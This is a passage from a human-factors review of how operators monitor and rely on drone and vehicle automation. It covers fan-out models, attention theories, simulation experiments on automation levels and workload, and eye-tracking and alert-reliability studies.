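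Only three people used each version of the aid, so the 36% is a rough estimate. Cummings and Mitchell used mouse clicks and time stamps to identify lost awareness, recording it when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. An operator who sat still while working out what to do could therefore be recorded as unaware. If an operator was busy with one drone and didn't know another needed help, the wait could be counted as queueing instead, provided they went to the second drone straight afterwards.

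The aid that gave recommendations caused a different problem. When participants had nothing else to do, they fixated on resolving the busy periods it predicted, and repeatedly asked to move targets to later times. Their attention went to the automation's advice about the future instead of the drones in flight. They lost track of the drones, and long queues formed.

### Why fan-out tends to be too high

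Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than in real use. On video, users redirected robots before the robots reached obstacles, gave them short trips because they didn't trust them with longer ones, and watched robots that were working well.

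Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided activity time by interaction time to get fan-out. If the robot works throughout the interaction, activity time is neglect time plus interaction time, and the two formulas give the same answer.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator believes it can. In their study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out, and their new model was more accurate. The robot's real ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the operator misjudges the robot's ability. In the drone example, a pilot who distrusts the drones and returns to each one after two minutes, although it could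 manage alone for five, has a fan-out of only 120/60 + 1 = 3 on the original formula.

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme regard neglect and interaction times as too crude to describe a team. They use logs of people at work to estimate how vehicles behave with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one the operator tends to choose. A simulation then combines these estimates. In their case study, the simulation described the observed teams accurately and could predict the effects of changes to the interface and the vehicles' autonomy. However, designers need a working system with people using it before they can build the model.

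### Does mental capacity shrink when there is little to do?

Fan-out is calculated as if an operator's time were equally useful in quiet and busy hours. Psychologists disagree about whether mental capacity stays the same as workload changes.

The older view is that capacity is fixed, at least in the short term. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single pool, with performance suffering when tasks use it up. Wickens later proposed several pools, because people in some experiments could do two tasks together perfectly well even when one became harder. Young and Stanton's *Attention and automation* summarizes his multiple resource theory as having separate resources for thinking and responding, for seeing and hearing, and for words and space. The police pilot should find it easier to follow a map while listening to the dispatcher than while reading the dispatcher's messages, since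 both the map and the messages need the eyes.

Most of the evidence for multiple resource theory comes from laboratory experiments with two tasks, which makes it hard to calculate workload in a real control room. Some results also don't fit the theory, which predicts that two tasks will both suffer if they draw on the same pool of resources and will hardly interfere if they draw on separate pools. Young and Stanton cite a 1997 experiment in which people tried to respond every three seconds while searching a display or tracking a target. Their timing got worse, but their searching and tracking did not.

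Young and Stanton propose malleable attentional resources theory, in which attentional capacity shrinks when demand falls. Suppose a pilot's full capacity is 100 and handling a sudden failure takes 60. With fixed capacity, the pilot could handle the failure even after an hour of watching quiet drones, but not if capacity had shrunk to 40 during that hour. The same pilot could have handled it on a moderately busy day.

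Their evidence is the ratio of correct answers on a secondary task to the time spent looking at that task. Ten correct answers give a ratio of 0.5 per second if they took 20 seconds of looking, and 0.25 if they took 40. In an earlier experiment by Young and Stanton, the ratio fell as workload fell, which they interpret as a loss of capacity. People with little else to do might also take their time, which would lower the ratio even if their capacity hadn't changed. Young and Stanton describe that experiment as the first investigation of the theory and say researchers still need to test the theory when automation fails and a person has to take over.

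The two theories are best compared during quiet periods, because both predict poor performance under very high workload. If capacity is fixed, an underloaded operator who looks at a failing drone should notice the fault at least as often as a moderately busy one, but if capacity shrinks when workload is low, the underloaded operator should miss more faults even after looking for just as long. Gaze records alone cannot test these predictions because they don't show whether the operator noticed the fault.

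### Predictions for a busy operator

The models predict that operators who trust the automation will monitor it less as their manual work increases. In SEEV, operators look at the manual task more often. In fan-out, they can spend all of a vehicle's neglect time on other tasks. Experiments should therefore find that operators under high workload look at reliable automation less often or more briefly, and take longer to notice its failures.

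Distrusted automation should get more attention than trusted automation at any workload. Its share of attention should grow with workload only if operators trust it less as they get busier. Researchers need to vary workload and reliability separately to find out whether operators check the automation more because they are busy or because they have seen it make errors.

Automation that repeatedly requests approval is likely to draw attention even from an operator who trusts it and would rather do something else. A flashing request raises salience, and frequent requests shorten neglect time. If the pilot in the fan-out example could leave the drone alone for only two minutes between one-minute interactions, instead of five, fan-out would fall from six to three. But the operator may only glance at each request, so researchers who count looks without measuring their duration could mistake compliance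 for monitoring.

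## Simulation experiments that vary automation level and pace of work

According to the models, busy operators will look less at automation they trust, and automation that repeatedly requires decisions will use up some of the time it saves. To test these predictions, researchers have to vary both the level of automation and the pace of work. In the main experiments with simulated drones, they recorded clicks, errors and ratings but not gaze, so the results are better evidence about reliance and engagement than about monitoring.

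### Four planning aids at two speeds

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* compares 12 people's performance with four planning aids and at two rates of unexpected events. Cummings and Mitchell used the same people's waiting times to revise the fan-out formula. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives fuller statistics.

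The four drones had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes, about four times the pace of a real mission. They flew themselves in every condition, and only the automation of the outermost control loop differed.

| Version | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | What the aid did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | Listed targets and times | Participant |
| Timeline | 2 | Drew the same schedule as colored bars | Participant |
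| Advice | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested which target to delay | Participant |
| Exception | 6 | Drew the timeline and offered a veto for up to 30 seconds before each action | Software |

Unexpected events included new targets and faults that forced a drone to return home. The easier session had seven events, which came one at a time, about three minutes apart. The harder session had 13, and two or three sometimes came within a minute.

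Scores were significantly lower in the harder session. In the easier session, the four versions produced similar scores, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to the gaps between events that gave participants time to recover from a mistake before the next problem. They saw participants become overwhelmed only in the harder session.

In that session the advice group scored lowest, although its aid was the only one designed to prevent overload. Cummings and Mitchell report that it scored significantly lower than all three other groups, but the earlier report by Mitchell and colleagues supports only the difference from the exception group. The overall difference between versions fell slightly short of the usual threshold for significance, and version and pace did not interact significantly. It is plausible that the advice lowered performance, but with only three people per version, the finding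 needs repeating.

The advice group's repeated requests to delay targets make it more plausible. Participants had to ask a simulated command center to approve each delay. The center almost always approved requests made 15 minutes ahead and never approved those made at the last moment. In the harder session, people in the advice group made an average of 27 requests, or almost one a minute, while the averages in the other groups ranged from 5 to 16.

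Each request took time, and moving one target often disrupted the rest of the drone's schedule. The display also highlighted a likely clash five minutes away as strongly as a doubtful one 15 minutes away, and under pressure participants treated both as equally certain. They watched the timeline and neglected the map. Some flew drones through threat areas, or tried to fire at a target while the drone was circling a different one.

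A police pilot could make the same mistake. Suppose the software warns that two drones will need landing decisions in 15 minutes. The pilot starts rearranging their flights while Drone 4 waits at the crane for an answer. The warning may be correct, but the pilot has neglected a current task to work on a problem that might have resolved itself.

People with the plain table had no convenient way to see distant clashes, so they dealt with the next few minutes and asked for a delay only when they were about to miss a deadline. They scored about as well as people with the timeline.

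The advice version left participants with more to do than management by consent, which did best in Ruff's 2002 experiment. In a consent system, the operator's part of the job ends with approving a proposal, but here accepting the advice only started a negotiation, and the participant still had to arm and fire by hand. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict Ruff's, even though the advice version is the closest of the four to consent.

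Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes without noticing, and missed six. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that it is better to ignore some drones for a while. The comparison rests on a few sessions, but the strategy makes sense when the drones fly themselves, since a neglected drone misses its targets but stays in the air.

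### Why management by exception looked both best and dangerous

The exception group had the shortest total waiting time and the highest ratings for understanding the current situation. Some of this advantage was built into the measures, because a drone that arms and fires by itself waits less at its target, and observers used waiting at targets as one of two indicators of whether a participant understood the situation. Cummings and Mitchell say the high awareness scores came from participants' answers to questions in a chat window. But Mitchell and colleagues report the same statistics for the observers' ratings, and explain that they dropped the question scores because the two measures disagreed.

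During each session, a message with an audio alert canceled some targets. Participants still destroyed seven canceled targets in the harder session, when events came quickly, and one in the easier session, when they came slowly, a significant difference. Each person nominally received three cancellations in the harder session and two in the easier one, or 36 and 24 in total, so the error rates were about 19% and 4%.

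People in the exception group made more of these errors than those with the timeline or the advice. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as complacency and automation bias, because participants let the software fire without checking its choice against the latest orders.

However, the table group, which had no automatic firing to rely on, destroyed the most canceled targets. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these participants were too absorbed in scanning the table, or had too little time between the cancellation and the shot. The experiment shows that a faster pace led to more wrong firings, but it gives only weak evidence that management by exception did, because the differences between versions were far from statistically significant.

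The exception group correctly stopped 13 automatic actions but used the veto box for only five of them. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues think participants saw planning as their own job and firing as the software's. If so, people may check automation less where designers have assigned it a whole task, even when they are active elsewhere in the same system.

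Automatic firing did not clearly leave people with more spare capacity either. The exception group answered the chat questions about as slowly as the table group, and workload ratings did not differ significantly between versions. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that participants had to make an extra effort to keep track of actions they no longer carried out.

### How often the automation proposes a new plan

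The advice version alerted the operator whenever it predicted a clash. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often such alerts appeared. Participants supervised several kinds of unmanned vehicle that searched for hidden targets and divided tasks among themselves. A planning program could calculate a new overall plan in seconds, but only the operator could approve it.

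*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes how the program prompted operators to consider new plans. When it had a better plan, a button turned green and a sound played, at intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or try to improve it. An operator who ignored the prompt lost nothing immediately, because the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan.

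More frequent prompts to replan raised workload and worsened overall system performance. At the shortest interval, an operator might have to compare two plans twice a minute while also identifying targets and approving weapons. About a third of participants ignored the set intervals and replanned when they chose. Those who followed the prompts performed better and had lower workload, but they may have been more skilled to begin with. Participants chose whether to follow the prompts, and those with video game experience tended to follow them more.

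These experiments measure compliance with prompts. In the follow-up, Clare and colleagues also measured engagement by letting 29 people use a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, each with a different starting interval.

Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions (62%), but the starting value strongly influenced the final one. The median interval at the end was still 30 seconds in sessions that started at 30 and 45 seconds in those that started at 45, but it fell to about 69 seconds in those that started at 120. Sessions that started with more frequent prompts again had worse system performance.

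Clare and colleagues conclude that operators successfully regulated how often they switched tasks. That may be true of those who used the dial, but many kept the rate the designers had chosen. A busy operator may not have enough attention left to adjust the automation that is interrupting them.

### Matched and mixed levels in linked tasks

Most control stations automate several tasks, and one task often leads to the next. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes a series of US Air Force experiments on such combinations. In the first experiment, participants routed one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longest at the high level because they spent time verifying the route produced by an imperfect aid. This monitoring, which was inferred from completion times, took more time than the automation saved.

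The second experiment linked two tasks. Whenever new imaging jobs arrived, participants first assigned them to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. The researchers automated each task to a low or a high degree, which gave four combinations. They also varied the reliability of the routing software.

Participants finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. So a highly automated first task could slow people down if they had to do most of the second one themselves. High automation also seemed to help participants analyze images, the most frequent task in the mission, probably because it left them more time to do so. This is one of the clearer signs in these experiments that automating one task can free attention for another.

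Participants had reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Matching levels again led to better performance on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun give the direction of these differences but not their size. They changed both the workload and some of the tasks between experiments, so the comparison can't show that matching matters more when people are busy.

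Their explanation is mode error, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. For example, the police pilot's software might automatically assign Drone 2 to a new call but leave the route to the pilot. The pilot may wait for the software to set the route too, and Drone 2 stays where it is. Remembering which step is automated takes attention that neither step would need alone. The researchers inferred mode errors from performance, so another possible explanation is that participants were slower because switching between two ways of working takes time.

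The experiments measured performance more directly than they measured whether operators turned towards automation. Still, their results weaken the assumption that adding automation to one task at a time reduces overall workload.

### Consent and exception under high and low demand

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, crossed level of automation with workload in a larger sample. At the University of Central Florida, 101 students each supervised four simulated drones for an hour. Their two main tasks were to count the diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols on an image and to check whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a blurred photograph.

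The software recommended an answer for each image and tank photograph, and was right 80% of the time. Each participant worked under either management by consent or management by exception, and had 30 seconds to answer an image or 20 seconds to answer a tank photograph. Lin raised demand from six tasks a minute to 14 by adding side tasks, such as answering chat questions, while keeping the number of images and tank photographs the same.

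High demand raised the average workload rating from 46 to 57 out of 100, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The level of automation had no significant effect on workload. Lin suggests that the two levels were too similar, or that participants under exception put the time they saved into the side tasks. In the second case, automation would have freed some attention without making the job feel easier.

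Participants followed 75.6% of recommendations under management by exception and 72.8% under management by consent. Lin reports this difference as an increase in reliance, but the measure is closer to compliance, because someone who checked every recommendation and made no mistakes would still follow 80% of them. Partial eta squared was 0.05, meaning that the level of automation accounted for about 5% of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors.

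Even this small difference may come from the scoring. Under consent, Lin counted items that timed out as cases where the participant had not followed the software, but left such items out of the formula for exception. Suppose people under consent followed 75.6% of the recommendations they answered and let 4% of all items time out. Their score would be 72.6%, almost exactly what Lin found, even though they treated the advice no differently from people under exception.

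Unopened items are better evidence of reliance because, under exception, leaving a photograph unopened means letting the software decide without any check. Participants left an average of 7.1 items per task unopened under exception and 5.1 under consent (partial eta squared 0.04). Higher demand had a larger effect, raising the average from 3.9 to 8.4 (partial eta squared 0.17). The log does not show whether participants chose to leave an item or were too busy to reach it, and the same limitation applies to the automatic actions in Ruff's 2004 studies.

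Participants showed no sign of relying more on the software's advice when demand was high. The share of recommendations they followed fell from 75.4% to 70.5% on the tank task and hardly changed on the easier image task. Unanswered photographs probably explain some of the fall, for the same scoring reason. Participants averaged 75.7% correct on the tank task, but would have scored about 80% by accepting every recommendation.

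Participants' trust ratings did not predict how often they followed the software's recommendations, but personality did to some extent. Under high demand, more conscientious people followed fewer recommendations on both tasks (correlations of about −0.35 and −0.37), perhaps because they felt they should take control themselves.

### Two hours with little to do

Ruff's team had thought people might leave more to the automation in longer trials, as their vigilance declined. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports a two-hour experiment that used the same simulator and the same two main tasks as Lin's, but at a pace of only about two tasks a minute. All 131 students worked under consent. The software was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of them and 60% for the other 64.

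As expected, people confirmed far more of the recommendations when the software was reliable (partial eta squared was 0.75 for the images and 0.62 for the tanks). People with the less reliable software also reported workload 0.44 standard deviations higher.

Participants became tired and much less engaged as the session went on, with engagement ratings falling by 1.31 standard deviations. On the tank task, they also confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations over time, especially when the software was unreliable. This effect of time was substantial (0.25), and it was surprising because tired people might be expected to save effort by accepting the software's answers. On the image task, confirmation rates also changed, but without a clear direction.

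Wohleber suggests that judging the software's advice is an extra task, and that tired participants dropped this task by ignoring the advice. Participants may also have learned from experience that the software was often wrong. Learning fits the steeper fall in how often participants followed the unreliable software, since they had followed it more often at first than its accuracy justified. It explains less well why they ended up following it too little, or why people whose software was right almost seven times out of eight also came to follow it less.

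On the tank task with unreliable software, accuracy stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell for an hour, then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when participants could see the drones nearing the end of their routes. At its lowest, accuracy was about two standard deviations below its starting level. The recovery suggests that motivation mattered, since people who had run out of mental capacity could not have recovered so quickly without a rest.

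The study measured compliance but did not vary the level of automation or the pace of work, so it cannot show what a busy operator would have done over two hours. It is still evidence against the idea that people drift into accepting automated advice whenever they get tired.

### When more automation frees attention

What each kind of automation left for the operator to do explains these results better than its position on a scale of levels.

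| Automation | Work it removed | Work it added or left |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic arming and firing | Arming and firing at each target | Checking for canceled targets |
| Warnings of busy periods | Finding future clashes | Deciding on delays and requesting them |
| Frequent new plans | Calculating a plan | Comparing plans at each prompt |
| Imperfect automatic routing | Working out the route | Verifying the route |
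| Recommended answers for images | Choosing an answer from nothing | Opening the image and judging the advice |

Automation saves time only if checking its work and correcting its mistakes takes less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose that planning a route by hand takes 20 seconds, checking an automatic one takes 8, and one automatic route in five is wrong and has to be planned again by hand. The operator then spends an average of 8 + 20/5 = 12 seconds per route, which saves 8 seconds. If the software doesn't show why it chose a route and checking takes 18 seconds, the average rises to 22 seconds, which is longer than planning by hand. These numbers are invented, but for the participants who spent longer on highly automated routing, checking and correcting took more time than the automation saved.

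Some automation also creates tasks that the operator would not otherwise have had. For example, nobody using the plain table tried to smooth out a busy period 15 minutes away. A new plan every 30 seconds saves no planning if the old one was good enough, and each prompt still interrupts whatever the operator was doing. Operators can easily handle these extra tasks and interruptions at a slow pace, which may be why the four planning aids produced similar scores until unexpected events began to overlap.

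An operator can always save time by not checking the automation. That may be the right decision for a route that only needs to be adequate. But if the automation controls a weapon, or a police drone descending towards a crowd, skipping the check risks letting it act on an order that somebody has just canceled.

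## Eye tracking and other direct measures of attention to automation

Eye tracking can show whether operators monitor automation more or less when they are busy, which researchers had to infer in most of the drone experiments. It doesn't measure engagement, and its only evidence of reliance is indirect: which displays an operator stops looking at.

### What gaze and brain signals can show

The eyes move in quick jumps, called saccades, with brief rests between them, called fixations. People take in most visual detail during fixations. The usual measure of attention to a display is dwell time, the share of time a person spends looking at it. If a pilot looks at the flight panel for six seconds in a minute, the panel's dwell time is 10%.

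A pilot who spends 10% of the time looking at a panel could glance at it for one second every ten seconds, or look for six seconds and then ignore it for 54. With regular glances, the pilot would look at the panel during any warning that lasted 15 seconds, but with one long look the pilot could miss the warning completely. Some researchers therefore also measure the time between fixations on a display.

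Another measure is gaze entropy, which describes how evenly people spread their looks. Cui and colleagues calculate it as:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the person is looking at display i. Looks divided equally among three displays give an entropy of 1.58. If one display gets 80% of the looks and the others 10% each, entropy falls to 0.92. A related measure, gaze transition entropy, describes how hard it is to predict the next look from the current one. It is zero for a pilot who always alternates between the video and the messages. Neither measure identifies the favored display, so staring at the flight panel can give the same entropy as staring at the video.

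Electrodes on the scalp can measure attention to sounds as well as sights by recording the brain's electrical response to an event such as a tone. One part of this response is the P3, a positive peak roughly a third of a second after the event. Researchers usually interpret a larger P3 as a sign that the person devoted more mental resources to the event.

None of these signals proves that somebody understood what they saw. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment on change blindness, the failure to notice a visible change. Participants monitored video from an aerial and a ground vehicle, and had to report when a target they had already found moved on the map. They noticed very few of these changes, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same time. A flashing status bar can thus draw an operator's attention to one part of the automation and cause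 them to miss a change in another.

### Missed failures when other tasks compete

The best-known experiments on complacency did not use an eye tracker. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a moving target centered by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel. Automation monitored for system malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed.

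For some participants, the automation detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than those with changing reliability.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Someone with nothing else to do can watch the gauges continuously and doesn't need to decide how far to trust the automation. When they also have to manage tracking and fuel, each look at the gauges takes time from another task.

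The experiments show that competing tasks make people miss failures, as the models of attention predict for trusted automation. However, Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the missed failures alone. They watched participants' eye movements informally on video and found no systematic difference between people whose automation had constant reliability and people whose automation had changing reliability.

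### How much checking is enough

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and reported the results in the 2004 proceedings edited by Vincenzi. They object that missed failures do not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks at the optimal rate will miss some. Researchers need to know that rate before they can call an operator complacent.

Their 24 participants did the same three tasks. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected 87.5% of them at high reliability, leaving two for the participant to catch, and 56.25% at low reliability, leaving seven. Each uncorrected malfunction lasted ten seconds before the gauge reset, and participants weren't told when they had missed one.

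Suppose a participant looks at the gauges at regular intervals. One look every ten seconds, or 60 per block, catches every failure, and one look every 20 seconds catches about half. Looking half as often means 30 fewer looks per block whether the automation's reliability is high or low, but the participant misses one extra failure when it is high and three or four when it is low. Checking less often may therefore be sensible when the automation is reliable, depending on how serious a missed failure is and how much the tracking improves.

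The six participants whose automation was constantly reliable detected the fewest failures and went the longest between looks at the gauges. The rarity of failures doesn't fully explain this, because participants whose automation changed in reliability detected more failures in their high-reliability blocks, where failures were just as rare.

The gaps between looks lengthened during the first 30 minutes, then shortened towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against the idea that long exposure to reliable automation makes people complacent. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between groups either, but the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting such a difference. Across all groups, participants with more trust tended to go longer between looks (correlation 0.34), and those who went longer between looks tended to detect fewer failures (−0.57).

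Their objection is sound, but it also applies to their own results. They did not calculate an optimal rate, so the experiment can't show whether participants with constantly reliable automation checked too little, only that they monitored less and missed more. Because everyone had the same three tasks, the difference came from the automation's reliability and not from workload.

According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, several eye-tracking studies also found that people who missed automation failures looked at the automated task less. In two other studies, moving the automated task to the center of the screen did not solve the problem. Shortening the distance the eyes have to travel may therefore not be enough to draw attention back from a manual task.

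More recent work has found a lasting decline in monitoring. Participants in *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) looked at the automated task less as time went on, while their trust in the automation rose. The decline could reflect complacency or learning how much checking the automation needed. Sato and colleagues favor learning, but without an optimal checking rate for comparison, the gaze data fit both explanations.

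### What happens when the manual task gets harder

*Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants tracked a target by hand at two levels of difficulty while an unreliable signaling system helped them monitor a set of gauges. The automation stayed the same at both levels.

In Sato's (2020) *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, participants looked at the automated task less when the tracking task was harder, even though they also trusted the automation less. Under the SEEV model, enough distrust could have led them to look at the automated task more despite the demands of the harder tracking, but here it did not.

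Cui and colleagues describe the same shift after reanalyzing the eye movements of 40 students in a later experiment. In each 20-minute trial, a light gave 28 correct and 12 false warnings of faults in four gauges. The researchers made the tracking task harder by doubling the frequency of the target's movement. Some participants also had to answer four spoken messages per trial and others 16, by changing a radio frequency with the mouse.

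When the tracking task was harder, participants' gaze became more concentrated (gaze entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58) and more predictable (transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19), mainly because they were less likely to look away from that task.

More frequent messages had the opposite effect on entropy, which surprised the researchers. Participants may have just looked at the radio display whenever a message told them to use it. Cui and colleagues instead think participants scanned more widely because they expected another message. They argue that 12 extra 30-second messages would have little effect on a 20-minute trial. But those messages total six minutes, or 30% of the trial, so the simpler explanation remains plausible. Either way, the wider scanning doesn't show that participants monitored the automation more, because they operated the radio by hand.

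Entropy is also hard to interpret as a sign of trust. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalyzed data on the same kind of task. People whose eye movements were more random trusted the automation's performance more. This is a correlation, so people who scanned widely may have seen the automation working and come to trust it, or people who trusted it may have felt free to look around.

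Even people who look at every automated display may miss more failures when they are busy. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes an experiment in which 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants looked at all three about equally often, despite their different reliability, and detected fewer failures under high workload. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which at least give the operator a reason to look.

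### When the vehicles themselves are harder to watch

In the tracking experiments, the extra workload came from a task that competed with the automation for attention. Workload can also rise because the automated vehicles are in a more complicated situation. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles closed in on the car from eight possible positions on the ground, or on the drone from 14 possible positions at three heights.

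Participants reported more workload and less situation awareness with the drone. The questionnaire divides situation awareness into the demands of the situation, the attention the person supplies, and how well the person understands what is happening. Participants reported higher demands and less understanding with the drone, but no drop in the attention they supplied.

This problem differs from that of the people with the harder tracking task, who looked away from the automation. Wang's participants had no other task to draw them away from watching for hazards and reporting them. The study did not record gaze, and people may be poor judges of how much attention they paid. The overall awareness score also subtracts demand, so a more demanding situation can lower the score even if the person knows just as much about it. The difference between the car and the drone may come from height, the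 larger number of positions, or both.

### Alerts that miss failures and alerts that sound too often

An operator who can depend on an alert doesn't need to watch the gauges it monitors. However, designers have to choose how much evidence of a fault will trigger the alert. A lower threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured how missed faults and false alarms affect where pilots look.

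In one study, 39 student pilots each flew one simulated drone to a series of targets. They answered questions about each target, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects on the way, and monitored gauges for system failures. Each pilot encountered ten failures. One group had no alerts, another had an audio alert that was always right, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable. One of these two groups got mostly false alarms (three, with one miss), and the other got mostly misses (three, with one false alarm). The researchers told these pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would occur.

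| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the gauges, when less busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time looking at the camera image, when less busy | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

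Perfect alerts more than halved the time that pilots spent looking at the gauges, which left them more time for the camera image. Pilots whose alerts sometimes missed failures knew that a drone could fail without an alert, so they relied on the alerts less. They looked at the gauges even more than pilots who had no alerts. They found 61% of the camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for pilots without alerts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

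False alarms mainly reduced compliance. When an alert sounded during a busy period, pilots who were used to false alarms took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with four seconds for pilots with miss-prone alerts. The pilots used to false alarms then spent about seven seconds longer confirming that the failure was real than pilots with perfect alerts did.

The delays are only approximate. Without alerts, pilots first looked an average of 19 seconds after a failure, but responded an average of 11.5 seconds after one. They can hardly have responded before they looked, so the two averages probably cover different sets of failures. The analyses also included only about eight pilots per group.

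All four groups detected every failure when they were less busy. Under high workload, both groups with imperfect alerts did much worse than the group with no alerts. Unreliable alerts thus created a need for checking that pilots could not meet when they were busy.

### Why false alarms reduce reliance too

Pilots with mostly false alarms had little reason to look at the gauges while their alerts were silent, because the alerts had caught nearly every failure. Yet they spent 11.3% of their time looking at the gauges, twice as much as pilots with perfect alerts. These gaze data don't fit the view that misses affect only reliance and false alarms affect only compliance.

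Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with many more errors. Their 32 students tracked a moving target by hand and also judged whether a gauge was within its allowed range. In 80 trials of 30 seconds, one group had 40 correct alerts, 32 false alarms and no misses. Another had eight correct alerts, 32 misses and no false alarms. Of the other two groups, one had perfect alerts and one had no alerts.

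The researchers measured tracking in the seconds before any failure or alert, when people who relied on the alerts could give tracking their full attention. The average tracking error was 182 in the group with misses and 243 in the group with false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the first two groups wasn't statistically significant, but the false-alarm group tracked clearly worse than the group with perfect alerts, even in trials where the alert stayed silent and nothing failed.

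Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. The usual explanation is that false alarms lower trust in the whole system. Participants may also have checked the gauge to prepare for the next alert, since an alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and already knowing the reading would help them judge the alert faster. Dixon and colleagues inferred attention from tracking errors and didn't record gaze, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

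People in the false-alarm group accepted 93% of the correct alerts and 35% of the false ones. People in the miss group caught about 95% of the failures that the automation missed, though their tracking got somewhat worse. They did far better than the busy pilots in the drone simulation, but these students expected frequent misses and had only one other task, while the pilots had several.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which alarms that were legitimate but needed no action increased trust and compliance. A police pilot, for example, may learn to ignore warnings about a crane that isn't there, but may trust the system more after a warning about a real crane that the drone would have cleared anyway. In a 2009 experiment, false alarms did more harm to people who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention, because they stopped using the aid, while misses did more harm to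 those who rated themselves as poor at it, because they relied on the aid too much.

### Attention when there is little to do

Brain responses suggest that operators don't monitor automation best in quiet periods, which would mean that workload isn't the only thing that keeps them from monitoring it. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 people drive a simulator at three speeds, in drives of about five minutes each. The drivers steered and controlled the speed themselves in half of the drives, while in the other half the car did both and they had to watch in case it drifted from its lane. Throughout, a tone sounded every second, and drivers pressed a button when they heard a rarer, higher one.

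The brain's response to the tones, called the P3, was smaller during automated driving, even though drivers rated automated driving as less demanding, which should have left more attention for the tones. In earlier studies, an easier main task had increased the brain's response to a second task. The difference appeared within minutes, so long-term fatigue is unlikely to be the cause, though the P3 also fell gradually over the whole experiment.

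The result fits Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking capacity, but drivers may have made less effort because the task required less. Although the P3 was smaller, drivers still responded correctly to more than 98% of the tones in every condition, and their reaction times barely changed. Solís-Marcos and colleagues measured attention to the tones but did not test how well drivers noticed the car's mistakes.

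Attention can also drift while the eyes stay on the automation. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles for 50 minutes on each of two days. The autopilot chose the wrong side for 40% of the obstacles on one day and 7% on the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking.

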